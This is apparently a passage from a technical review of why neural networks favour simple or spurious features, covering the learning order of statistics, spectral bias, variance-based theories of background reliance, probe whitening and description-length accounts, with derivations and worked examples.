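Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them throughout training on artificial ones. They proposed two criteria for a network that uses statistics only up to order $k$. If images of class A are given the low-order statistics of class B, the network should classify them as B, and removing all higher-order structure should not lower its accuracy.

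For the first criterion, they changed each image as little as possible while moving the class to a new average and covariance. If class A has average $\mu_A$ and covariance $\Sigma_A$, and class B has $\mu_B$ and $\Sigma_B$, the edit is

$$T(x)=\mu_B+\Sigma_A^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_A^{1/2}\Sigma_B\Sigma_A^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_A^{-1/2}(x-\mu_A).$$

When a simpler, mostly first-order method edits a photograph of a dog towards the goldfish class, the result still looks like a dog, with reddish fur and slightly darker grass. The test of the second criterion uses generated images that match a class's low-order statistics and are otherwise as random as possible.

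The experiments trained modern convolutional networks and vision transformers of several sizes on CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, another set of digits called SVHN, and a new set of 200,000 ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, a network that ignored the edits would keep answering with the original class, so it would give the new label far less than 10% of the time. Every network scored well above 10%, and one type, ConvNeXt, peaked at over 40% after about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps. Even then, many edited photographs did not get the new label, so low-order statistics did not determine every answer.

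Accuracy peaked early on random images that matched only the dataset's first-order statistics, and peaked later and higher on those that also matched its second-order statistics. By the end of training it had fallen, often to below chance. The exceptions were simple datasets such as MNIST, where random images with the right averages and covariances already look like digits. Network size made little difference.

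Belrose and colleagues motivate the order by expanding the average loss around the average image $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)]=L(\mu)+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}\,\mathbb{E}[(x_i-\mu_i)(x_j-\mu_j)]+\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i,j,k}\frac{\partial^3L}{\partial x_i\partial x_j\partial x_k}\,\mathbb{E}[(x_i-\mu_i)(x_j-\mu_j)(x_k-\mu_k)]+\dots$$

Each term pairs a statistic of the data with the network's sensitivity to it. The coefficients shrink as $1/n!$, so the higher terms should matter little early in training and grow as training adapts the derivatives to the data. This argument is plausible but not a proof, because it assumes that the derivatives of an untrained network are well behaved.

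In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) found the same order in networks trained without labels. They trained a network to remove noise from greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. For about the first 1,000 steps, it did equally well on real photographs and on Gaussian samples with the same means and covariances. After that, it did better on the real photographs.

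### Short word sequences

The simplest way to represent text as numbers is to give each position in a sequence one entry for every token in the vocabulary, which is 1 if that token is there and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the entry for "the" at position 3 by the entry for "gull" at position 4 gives 1 only when "the gull" appears at those positions, so the average of the product is the frequency of that pair. Belrose and colleagues prove that, in general, the statistics of order $n$ are the frequencies of $n$-grams, or combinations of $n$ tokens. Single-token frequencies (unigrams) are therefore first-order, and pair frequencies (bigrams) are second-order.

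They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and many checkpoints saved throughout training. They generated two kinds of nonsense text. In the unigram text, each token follows the unigram frequencies of Pythia's training data, and in the bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. The models' loss reached a low point between about 64 and 256 steps, first on the unigram text and then on the bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models' predictions had come to fit real sentences.

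After that the loss fell again, which it did not do in the image networks. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which a model picks up the pattern of a text from its earlier tokens. In the largest model, predictions at that stage did improve over the course of each sequence.

The theorem also applies to combinations with gaps, such as "the … gull", which the experiments left out. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, covered these by making imitations of Wikipedia text that include interactions between tokens anywhere in a sequence, up to a chosen order. They generated the text with a simplified transformer whose depth sets the maximum order. With $n$ layers it can represent interactions of up to $2^{n-1}+1$ tokens, so one, two and three layers give orders of two, three and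 five.

They then trained an ordinary transformer on the real text and tested it on the imitations. Its loss was similar on all of them for about the first 20 passes through the data. After about 60 passes, the loss stopped improving on the low-order imitations but continued to fall on the high-order ones.

Later work supports these results. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models' predictions correlated first with unigram frequencies, then bigrams, then trigrams, across model sizes and architectures. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) treats this order of learning as an established finding.

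### Amplitude before phase

An image can also be written as a sum of waves of light and dark. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its crests. If a pattern is equally likely to appear anywhere in the image, the amplitudes determine all the covariances between pixels, and the phases carry only higher-order information. Edges appear where the crests of many waves line up. Combining the amplitudes of a snake photograph with the phases of a bird photograph produces an image that looks like a noisy bird.

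Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, used this to separate low-order from high-order statistics. They trained a small network to tell cotton from lace in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, then tested it on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. When the network first began to improve, it did about equally well on normal and swapped patches, so it was using only amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches, showing that it had begun to use phases.

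To explain the delay, Ricci and colleagues analysed a neuron that has to distinguish two kinds of input, each with $N$ values. The two kinds have the same averages and covariances and differ only in the phase of one wave. A random starting direction overlaps the directions the neuron needs by about $1/\sqrt N$. The push towards those directions is proportional to the cube of the overlap, because they show up only in fourth-order statistics. It would be proportional to the overlap itself if they showed up in second-order statistics. For a patch of 256 pixels, the overlap is about 1/16 and its cube about 1/4,096, so the push is roughly 256 times weaker. Ricci and colleagues prove that, when all waves are equally strong on average, the neuron cannot learn from far fewer than $N^3$ examples, which is about 17 million for such a patch.

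Real networks learn phases much sooner than that. Ricci and colleagues attribute this to the uneven amplitudes of natural images, where coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones. When they set every amplitude to one, learning started much later. When they gave both classes the same natural amplitudes, learning was fast again, even though these amplitudes carried no information about the label. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes behaved the same way.

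Their explanation is that training quickly finds the few directions with the most variance, then has to search only those for a useful phase. They calculate that this reduces the number of examples needed from about $N^3$ to little more than $N$. They state this part as a conjecture because they did not calculate how the randomness of training affects the result.

Strong low-order structure can therefore speed up the learning of high-order structure, whereas in gradient starvation a strong feature hinders the learning of a weaker one. These results are compatible because the shared amplitudes did not predict the label, so they could not reduce the loss by themselves. The sea behind a gull predicts the label, so it could direct a network towards useful sine waves but also remove the training signal for learning from them.

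### Two meanings of "frequency"

Researchers use "frequency" in different senses for images and functions. The frequency of the waves in an image describes how fine a detail is. A smooth sky has mostly low frequencies, while feathers have high ones. The frequency of a function describes how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to fit a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles over the range of a single input. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had up to ten times the amplitude. This tendency is called spectral bias.

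Rahaman and colleagues give two reasons why networks learn low frequencies before high ones. First, a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function, and the strength of its high-frequency components falls off as a power of the frequency, so a change in the weights corrects high-frequency errors more slowly. Second, large high-frequency components require large weights, which training builds up only gradually. In an experiment on MNIST, they added noise to the labels, and this noise oscillated as the overall size of the pixel values increased. Slowly varying noise harmed performance on clean labels from early in training, while the network fitted quickly varying noise only late in training.

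A classifier can use a high image frequency and still have a low function frequency, or the reverse. For example, a classifier that labels an image "lace" whenever it has enough fine detail uses a high image frequency, but its output varies slowly with the amount of detail. If a classifier's label instead flips back and forth with each small change in overall brightness, it uses the lowest image frequency but has a high function frequency.

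This distinction matters for interpreting *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* by Şirin, Hou and colleagues (June 2026). They trained networks to recognise textures such as tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground, then removed one band of image frequencies at a time from the test images to measure how much accuracy depended on each band. The networks relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry shading and camera effects. When the researchers trained and tested new networks on images without these frequencies, accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points on ordinary test images and by up to 40 on images with artificial fog. On CIFAR-10, whose classes differ mainly in shape, the gain was only 0.6 points.

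They also used photographs of animals and objects in settings such as grass, rock and water, which made the task closer to Waterbirds. In two tests on settings absent from training, removing the lowest frequencies from the images improved accuracy by 8 and 4 points.

As on Waterbirds, these networks passed over a more predictive feature. A preference for slowly varying functions does not explain why, because a function that varied slowly with the weave of a fabric would also have had a low function frequency and would have been more accurate. Şirin and colleagues nevertheless list spectral bias among the known shortcuts in photographs of objects. Low image frequency also differs from low order, because the amplitude of a wave is a second-order statistic whether the wave is coarse or fine.

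There may still be an indirect link. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) added noise to CIFAR-10 labels. The noise had a fixed function frequency but depended on image waves of different fineness. Networks learned it most readily when it depended on fairly coarse waves. One possible reason is that fine waves are weak in natural photographs, so a function has to change more steeply to respond to them. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also suggest the greater density of training examples along coarse waves, or the convolutional architecture, as possible causes, but they leave the question open.

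### From the order of learning to the choice of feature

Unlike most of the other definitions, this definition can be applied to photographs and text without naming the features first. The main obstacle is the amount of data it needs. For colour photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, the covariance matrix has about 150 million entries, and a table of third-order statistics would have nearly two trillion. Belrose and colleagues collected 20,000 photographs per class to estimate the covariances well, while the training set of the Waterbirds dataset has only about 1,100 photographs of waterbirds.

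However, the definition does not predict whether a network relies on the sea or the gull, because each has statistics of every order. The sea makes the average pixel bluer, gives neighbouring pixels similar values, and has wave crests with sharp edges. The gull adds white near the middle of the picture, a region of similar pixels and an outline. The averages and covariances of the waterbird class mix the contributions of both. When Refinetti and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 into two groups, they put birds with ships because both usually appear against a blue background. A network that used only average colours might therefore recognise birds mostly by the sky, but this would be due to the backgrounds in the photographs, not the order of the statistic.

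A network may also learn a statistic early without relying on it at the end of training. The image networks that Belrose and colleagues tested largely stopped responding to averages and covariances alone. On Waterbirds, features compete, and whether the network still relies on the early statistics at the end depends on whether they leave enough error for it to keep learning.

It is also unclear how much of this order comes from the network rather than the data. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may learn the most common patterns first, and that low-order patterns may be common because of nature or the way people collect data. They say that neither the distributional bias nor spectral bias is a straightforward generalisation of the other, and leave open whether a single theory could cover both.

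The definition comes closest to separating a shortcut from a core feature in text. The link between the word "never" and the label "contradiction" depends on single-word frequencies, while an actual contradiction between two sentences depends on combinations of several words across both. A model should therefore learn the shortcut first. The $n$-gram experiments make this plausible, but they tested how well models predict missing or following words, not how they classify sentence pairs.

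## The variance of a feature in high dimensions

Bombari and Mondelli also base their definition of simplicity on the covariances that networks pick up early in training. In their account, a background is easy to learn because its pixels vary together. When one pixel is sea blue, most of the others are too, whereas the pixels of a bird change in many different ways from one photograph to the next.

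A covariance matrix lists the covariance of every pair of inputs, with each input's own variance on the diagonal. Its eigenvectors are directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. Suppose an image's background has 1,000 pixels, each with variance 1. If the pixels are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the pixels tend to brighten and darken together, so the largest eigenvalue is 500.5 and the other 999 are 0.5 each.

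Bombari and Mondelli measure the simplicity of a spurious feature by the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix. This eigenvalue grows with the number of pixels and with how strongly they are correlated. Doubling every pixel value quadruples it.

### A formula for reliance on the background

Each input has a core block $x$ and a spurious block $y$, each containing $d$ numbers, and its label is $g$. In the gull photograph, $x$ would be the pixels of the bird and $y$ those of the sea. The label is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ plus noise, so the sea correlates with the label only because it correlates with the bird.

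The graded shuffling test that Bombari and Mondelli use measures a model's reliance on the background as

$$C=\mathrm{Cov}\big(f([\tilde x,y]),\,g\big),$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $\tilde x$ is an independent draw of the core block. A high $C$ guarantees errors when birds and backgrounds no longer go together. If the output and the label both have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error on such data is at least $2-2\sqrt{1-C^2}$. For $C=0.8$ this is 0.8, not much better than the error of 1 from always answering 0.

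The theory covers ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. Without the penalty, and with at least as many examples as inputs, $C$ is zero in expectation, because the fitted weights equal the true weights plus an error that comes only from label noise. The true weights on the background are zero, and the noise is unrelated to the background, so the errors average out to zero. Hermann and colleagues' linear networks, which had no penalty, likewise showed little bias towards an amplified shortcut.

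With a penalty, $C$ approaches

$$C_\Sigma(\lambda)=\theta^{*\top}\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}P_y\,\Sigma\,\theta^*$$

as the number of inputs and examples grows. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the whole input, $\theta^*$ holds the true weights, and $P_y$ keeps only the background entries. The effective regularisation $\tau$ is the solution of

$$1-\frac{\lambda}{\tau}=\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\big],$$

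where $n$ is the number of examples. It is close to $\lambda$ when there are many examples for each input and larger when there are few.

The formula also depends on how closely the background follows the bird. Bombari and Mondelli read this from the Schur complement,

$$S=\Sigma_{yy}-\Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\Sigma_{xy},$$

where the subscripts mark the parts of $\Sigma$ that belong to each block. For normally distributed data, $S$ is the covariance that remains in the background once the bird is known. If its eigenvalues are small, the bird almost determines the background.

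### One core variable and one spurious variable

Suppose each block is a single number. The core variable has variance 1 and a true weight of 1, the spurious variable has variance $v$, and their correlation is $a$. The formula becomes

$$C=\frac{a^2v\,\tau}{(1+\tau)(v+\tau)-a^2v}.$$

With $a=0.8$ and $\tau=0.5$, $C$ is about 0.20 for $v=1$ and 0.31 for $v=4$, and it approaches 0.37 as $v$ grows. When $\tau=0$, $C$ is 0 for any $v$.

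The case $v=1$ shows why a penalty creates reliance on the background. The variance is 1.8 along the direction of the two variables' sum and 0.2 along the direction of their difference. The true weights (1, 0) are half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). The penalty multiplies the part along each direction by $s/(s+\tau)$, where $s$ is the variance along that direction. It therefore keeps 78% of the sum part but only 29% of the difference part, which is the only part that distinguishes the bird from its usual background. The weights become 0.53 on the bird and 0.25 on the background.

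Raising $v$ to 4 lowers the weight on the spurious variable to 0.19, but the variable now varies twice as widely, so its effect on the output still grows by about half. A feature with more variance needs a smaller weight to produce the same effect, so the penalty is smaller.

Bombari and Mondelli draw the link between reliance and the largest eigenvalue from an upper limit on $C$ that contains the factor

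$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{yy})-\lambda_{\min}(S)}{\lambda_{\min}(S)}.$$

With one variable per block, this factor equals $a^2/(1-a^2)$, which does not depend on $v$. In this case, the exact formula, rather than the limit, supports their definition.

### The trade-off with test error

People use ridge penalties because an unpenalised model fits some of the noise in its training labels. Bombari and Mondelli's default simulation has 400 inputs in each block, 2,000 examples, and label noise with a variance of 0.25. Their formulas give the following values, where the test error is for new data of the same kind and excludes the noise that no model could predict.

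| Penalty $\lambda$ | Test error | Reliance $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.11 |

The penalty that gives the lowest test error therefore makes the model rely on the background. This reliance does little harm on ordinary test data, because the background is still correlated with the bird and partly replaces the information the penalty removed.

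Bombari and Mondelli prove that the best penalty lies in a range where $C$ is positive and still rising, if the core inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and there are enough examples. In this simulation, their condition would require more than 200,000 examples. The trade-off evidently appears with far fewer, but we can't tell from the theorem how general it is at realistic sizes.

Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty, because gradient descent learns the directions with the most variance first.

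In the last row of the table, $C$ falls under a strong penalty because all the outputs shrink, not because the model relies more on the core feature. In the two-variable case with $v=4$, raising $\tau$ from 0.5 to 50 lowers $C$ from 0.31 to 0.05, but the spurious variable's effect on the output goes from slightly smaller than the core variable's to about three times as large. If the sign of the output decided between waterbird and landbird, the model with $\tau=50$ would depend more on the background than the model with $\tau=0.5$.

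### Gaussian data, coloured digits, boats and trucks

In their Gaussian simulations, Bombari and Mondelli set $\lambda=1$ and gave one background input more variance than the rest. $C$ rose as they increased this variance, and the formula gives a rise from 0.33 to 0.82 as the variance goes from 2 to 15. When they kept the variance at 2 and weakened the background's correlation with the core block, $C$ fell. The formula gives a drop from about 0.45 to 0.25 as the smallest eigenvalue of the Schur complement goes from 0.1 to 0.8.

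The first of these results overstates the effect of variance. The simulation kept the Schur complement fixed at 0.5, so increasing the background's variance also increased its correlation with the core input, from 0.87 to 0.98. If the correlation had stayed at 0.87, $C$ would have reached only about 0.55. Variance alone therefore explains a little less than half of the rise.

The simulation also made the label depend on the one core input that was tied to the high-variance background input. If the label had depended on any other core input, $C$ would have stayed near 0.13 however large the largest eigenvalue became. The variance that matters is the background's variance along the direction that correlates with the label. For example, photographs of the sea may differ most between sunny and overcast days, but that difference may have nothing to do with the birds in them.

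For Color-MNIST, Bombari and Mondelli used 1,000 or 2,000 images of zeros and ones, whose colour matched the digit about 93% of the time. Linear regression on the pixels behaved as the theory predicts. $C$ was close to zero with almost no penalty, peaked at a penalty of about 10 (compared with about 1 for the Gaussian data) and then fell. At penalties around 0.1, test error was still falling while $C$ was rising. When colour and digit were more weakly linked, $C$ was lower at every penalty.

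This agreement is encouraging because Color-MNIST breaks the theory's assumption that the two features occupy separate blocks. The colour fills the digit's own pixels, so the features are added together. When features overlap like this, even the true weights can produce a nonzero $C$.

Bombari and Mondelli used 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10. They treated the middle 22 by 22 pixels of each 32-by-32 image as the core feature and the border as the background. Adding increasing amounts of random noise to the border lowered the largest eigenvalue's share of the border's total variance from roughly 0.3 to 0.1, and $C$ fell with it.

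They describe the noise as a way of whitening the background, or evening out its variance, but it also hides the background. In the two-variable case with $v=1$, adding independent noise of variance 1 to the spurious variable doubles its variance but halves $C$, from 0.20 to 0.10, because the correlation drops. A drop in correlation could also explain the CIFAR-10 result, so that result is weak evidence that variance makes a background easy.

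### Why wide networks behave as if penalised

Bombari and Mondelli trained a neural network with 300 hidden units on Color-MNIST and on the boats and trucks. $C$ stayed well above zero even at penalties close to zero, so the network did not follow the rule that reliance disappears without a penalty.

To explain this, they analysed a random-features model,

$$f(z)=\phi(Vz)^{\top}\theta,$$

where $z$ is the whole input, $V$ is a fixed random matrix with $p$ rows, $\phi$ is an activation function, and training adjusts only $\theta$. The activation function splits into a linear part, of strength $\mu_1$, and a non-linear remainder, of strength $\tilde\mu$. With many inputs, the remainders of two different examples are almost unrelated. The matrix of similarities between training examples is then close to that of a linear model, plus a constant on the diagonal:

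$$\frac{\Phi\Phi^{\top}}{p}\approx\mu_1^2\,\frac{ZZ^{\top}}{2d}+\tilde\mu^2I,$$

where the rows of $Z$ are the training inputs and those of $\Phi$ are their random features.

A ridge penalty adds a constant to the diagonal as well. The model can use each example's own remainder to fit that example's label, which takes pressure off the linear weights just as a penalty does. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, when $p$ is much larger than $n$, its predictions approach those of linear regression with the penalty

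$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2\tilde\mu^2d}{\mu_1^2n}+\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2p}\,\lambda.$$

The first term remains when $\lambda=0$, so such a model always relies on the background to some extent. Adding parameters shrinks the second term, which lowers the effective penalty towards the first term. Whether this raises or lowers reliance depends on which side of the peak the model starts on.

An experiment with 20,000 random units and no explicit penalty supports the result. With the tanh activation, the effective penalty is about 0.05, the formula gives a $C$ of about 0.16, and the measured $C$ was clearly positive. With an almost linear activation, the effective penalty is about 0.005, the formula gives a $C$ of about 0.02, and the measured $C$ was close to zero.

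### Equalising the variance

If high variance leads models to rely on a shortcut, equalising variance should make them more robust. Holstege and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the outputs of an existing network. They whitened the data, which means rescaling it to equal variance in every direction. This requires no background labels and no decision about which pixels are background.

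In the ridge model, whitening makes the penalty shrink every direction equally, so the fitted weights are the true weights divided by $1+\tau$, and the weight on the background is zero. Standardising each variable separately is less effective. With a correlation of 0.8 and $\tau$ still at 0.5, it reduces $v$ from 4 to 1, but $C$ falls only from 0.31 to 0.20 because the sum and difference of the variables still have unequal variances.

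Holstege and colleagues also analysed a classification task in which the core feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class and an amplified spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time. When there are more noise inputs than examples, their formula for the whitened classifier gives the core feature about 46 times the influence of the spurious one, regardless of the amplification.

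A pretrained ResNet-50 was fine-tuned on Waterbirds, and probes were trained on its last hidden layer. Whitening the layer's features first raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardising, so standardising was about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. The variance of individual coordinates is evidently not what matters in a trained network, where each coordinate may mix several features.

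The probes changed as the theory predicts. Without preprocessing, they lay mostly along the directions with the largest variance, and after whitening they used directions with much less variance. This is the best evidence so far that the background's variance contributes to the shortcut on Waterbirds. But whitening changes every direction at once, so the experiment does not show that the high-variance directions carried the background.

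The result was different on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words such as "never" are the shortcut. Whitening again moved the probe to directions with less variance, but accuracy on the worst group did not change significantly. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that a model may need them to judge the sentences. Their counts fit the first suggestion. Only 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so this feature varies little across the dataset, but it is a strong clue because 76% of those pairs are contradictions.

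Low-variance directions can mislead a probe too. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that read a quantity from a network's internal activations. Along each principal direction, the probe's weight is

$$w=\frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance}+\lambda/n}.$$

Without a penalty on large weights, a probe can give a huge weight to a direction with almost no variance because of a tiny accidental covariance with the target. In one experiment, researchers fitted probes for people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B, then changed the model's activations along each probe's direction to see whether the model's answer moved to the intended decade. Using the unpenalised probe's direction left the error at 13.7, the same as making no change. Using the direction from a strongly penalised probe reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved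 by a direction optimised for this purpose.

The result from Emneby and colleagues shows a drawback of treating all directions equally, although they did not study shortcuts. Holstege and colleagues met the same problem in simulations with about as many noise inputs as examples. Simple whitening inflated the noise directions with the smallest variance and accuracy dropped, so they used a corrected estimate of the variances.

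### Cutting a photograph into blocks

To calculate $C$ for a photograph, someone has to specify which pixels show the object and which show the background. The square that Bombari and Mondelli cut from CIFAR-10 images is a rough guess because it includes sky above a small boat and leaves out the ends of a large truck. Waterbirds has exact outlines, but the bird's shape and position differ between images, so no fixed set of pixels can serve as the core block, and the covariance matrices of the two blocks are not defined. The formula could still be applied to the outputs of a trained network if someone first found which directions in them represent the bird.

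The theory also assumes that the label is a weighted sum of the core inputs, but no weighted sum of pixels can recognise a gull wherever it appears in an image. If the model cannot extract the bird, the background adds information that the model lacks, and even an unpenalised regression will use it. The random-features model has the same limit, because its predictions approach those of a linear model. Neither model learns features, so the theory cannot explain how a network learns to represent a bird, or why that takes longer than learning to represent the sea.

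A shortcut can also have no linear correlation with the label. Suppose every sea is either much darker or much brighter than the land, equally often, so that sea and land have the same average brightness. Brightness would then identify the background perfectly but have zero covariance with the label, like the symmetric slabs that Shah and colleagues used. The formula gives $C=0$ however much the brightness varies, but a network with a hidden layer could learn this shortcut, and shuffling the birds would then reveal a positive $C$.

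## The length of the shortest description

A rule that counts both very dark and very bright backgrounds as sea has no linear correlation with the label, but you can state it in one short sentence. Marty and colleagues measure simplicity by how short such a description can be. In their account, a trained network behaves as if it had to transmit its training labels in as few bits as possible.

Suppose Alice has the bird photographs and their labels, while Bob has only the photographs. Alice could send Bob every label, at about one bit each. She could also send a model that predicts the labels, followed by whatever Bob needs to correct its predictions. A label to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so the corrections are as long as the model's cross-entropy loss, counted in bits. For a model $p$ and $N$ examples, the length of this two-part code is

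$$J(p)=L(p)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to state the model. Averaged over possible training sets, and leaving out a term that is the same for every model, this becomes

$$L(p)+N\,D(p).$$

Here $D(p)$ is the number of extra bits per label that the model needs compared with the best possible predictor. Alice sends the model only once but sends these extra bits for every example, so the model that gives the shortest total message can change as the training set grows.

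### Two thresholds in the amount of data

The figures in this example are invented. A model that uses the background takes 500 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.5 bits per label. A model that uses the bird takes 5,000 bits and has an excess of 0.05. A third model, which recognises individual lakes and woods and stores which birds live there, takes 50,000 bits and has no excess. The total lengths in bits are as follows.

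| Photographs | Background model | Bird model | Location model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,050 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,500 | 5,500 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 50,500 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 900,000 | 450,500 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 1,000,500 | 105,000 | 50,000 |

The bird model becomes cheaper than the background model at

$$N=\frac{L_{\text{bird}}-L_{\text{background}}}{D_{\text{background}}-D_{\text{bird}}}=\frac{4{,}500}{0.45}=10{,}000.$$

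Below this threshold, more data would make the classifier more robust. Above the second threshold, at 900,000 photographs, the location model gives the shortest total description, and it may fail at a lake that was not in its training data. The switch to the location model can happen only if the bird does not predict the label perfectly, for instance because some birds are blurred or some labels are wrong. If the location model took fewer than 5,500 bits to describe, the bird model would never give the shortest total description, and there would be no range between the two thresholds.

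When two features both predict the label perfectly, as in MNIST-CIFAR, the theory favours the one with the shorter description, however large the training set is. It therefore allows for extreme simplicity bias.

On Waterbirds, the background leaves about 0.24 bits of uncertainty per label, or roughly 1,200 bits over the whole training set. The theory predicts that a network will use the bird only if describing a bird model takes less than 1,200 bits more than describing a background model. Memorising the mismatched photographs would not change this much, because listing them takes about as many bits as correcting them. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex models, since the network has already learned some of the structure they need. That would fit Qiu and colleagues' finding that a network with random starting weights failed to learn the bird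 at all.

### Measuring a model's cost while it learns

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so we have to measure $L(p)$ another way. Sending every weight would take far too many bits. The small network that Marty and colleagues used has about 850,000 weights, which come to 27 million bits at ordinary precision.

Prequential coding transmits the labels without sending the weights. Alice and Bob first agree on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure. Alice encodes the first label using the untrained network's prediction, and both then train their copies on that example. She encodes the second label using the updated network's prediction, and so on. Bob ends up with the same trained network as Alice, although she has sent only labels. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses on each example before the network trains on it. *The Description Length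 of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) used this method to compress the MNIST labels to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their length without a model.

To estimate the cost of the model alone, Marty and colleagues subtract the loss that the final network $p_N$ would still have:

$$L(p_N)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log_2 p_N(y_i\mid x_i)-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)\big],$$

where $p_i$ is the network trained on the examples before the $i$th. This is the area between the learning curve and its final level. If a network needs 1 bit per label for the first 1,000 examples and 0.1 bits after that, its model costs 900 bits. A simple feature, by this measure, is one that the network learns from few examples. Retraining after every example would take too long, so researchers retrain at a few training-set sizes that grow roughly exponentially.

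It is not obvious that this difference measures the length of a model, since Alice uses every bit to send labels. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the estimate useful but not rigorous. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, partially justify it. They subtract the final network's loss on its own training labels, and prove that the expected difference is at least the description length of the trained weights. This length is measured with a code that gives short descriptions to weights that the same training procedure often produces. The proof needs a condition that fails when the network underfits, or when it memorises so strongly that the weights almost reveal the labels. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the difference correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. The difference was calculated for whole networks,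 not for single features.

The choice of what to subtract matters most for noise. Yang and colleagues subtract the final training loss, which is close to zero when a network memorises random labels, so their measure counts nearly all the bits as part of the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the loss on new examples, which gives random labels a value near zero. Marty and colleagues also use new examples, so their measure mostly leaves out memorisation.

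Training also doesn't necessarily find the shortest description. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, trained transformers to compute the parity of strings of bits, using a loss that included the number of bits needed to describe the weights. A solution they built by hand needed about 870 bits for its weights and was always right, even on strings of lengths not used in training. Training from random weights produced a network that needed about 2.8 million bits. It was perfect on the training strings but only 60.4% accurate on the other lengths. Parity has a short description that is hard to find by gradient descent, so a theory of what networks learn has to measure how hard a pattern is for the learner to learn, as prequential coding does.

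### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on a variant of Colored MNIST with images from two environments. In one, red goes with the label for high digits and green with the label for low ones, and in the other the colours are reversed. In some versions, the last column of pixels also contains a watermark, a random pattern from a bank specific to the image's environment. A network that has memorised both banks can use the watermark to identify the environment, then read the label from the colour.

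They examined two settings closely:

- **Colour against digit.** Three-quarters of the images come from one environment, and there is no watermark. Colour predicts the label 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits per label, while the digit predicts it perfectly.
- **Digit against watermark.** The environments are equally common, so colour alone is useless. A random 15% of the labels are flipped, so the digit leaves 0.61 bits per label. The watermark and colour together predict the label perfectly, but each bank holds 50 patterns.

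Marty and colleagues measured the description length of each feature by training separate networks on images in which they had shuffled everything except that feature. From these lengths, they predicted the training-set size at which the preferred feature should change. They then trained ordinary networks on the original images and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images. They counted the preference as having switched at the training-set size where shuffling the second feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the first.

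With few images, the networks in the first setting relied on colour, and with more images they relied on the digit. In the second setting, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate sizes, then gave way to the watermark. Marty and colleagues also varied the noise in the features and the number of watermark patterns. Across all these configurations, the predicted and observed switches had a Pearson correlation of 0.976 and were close to equal. Noisier colours led to an earlier switch to the digit, and larger banks delayed the switch to the watermark. (A caption in the paper gives the effect of larger banks the wrong way round.)

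The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks switched gradually. Marty and colleagues attribute this to considering only candidate models that use one kind of feature. Near a threshold, a model that has learned part of the digit and still uses some of the colour may give a shorter total description than a model that uses only one of them.

### Probing cost in language models

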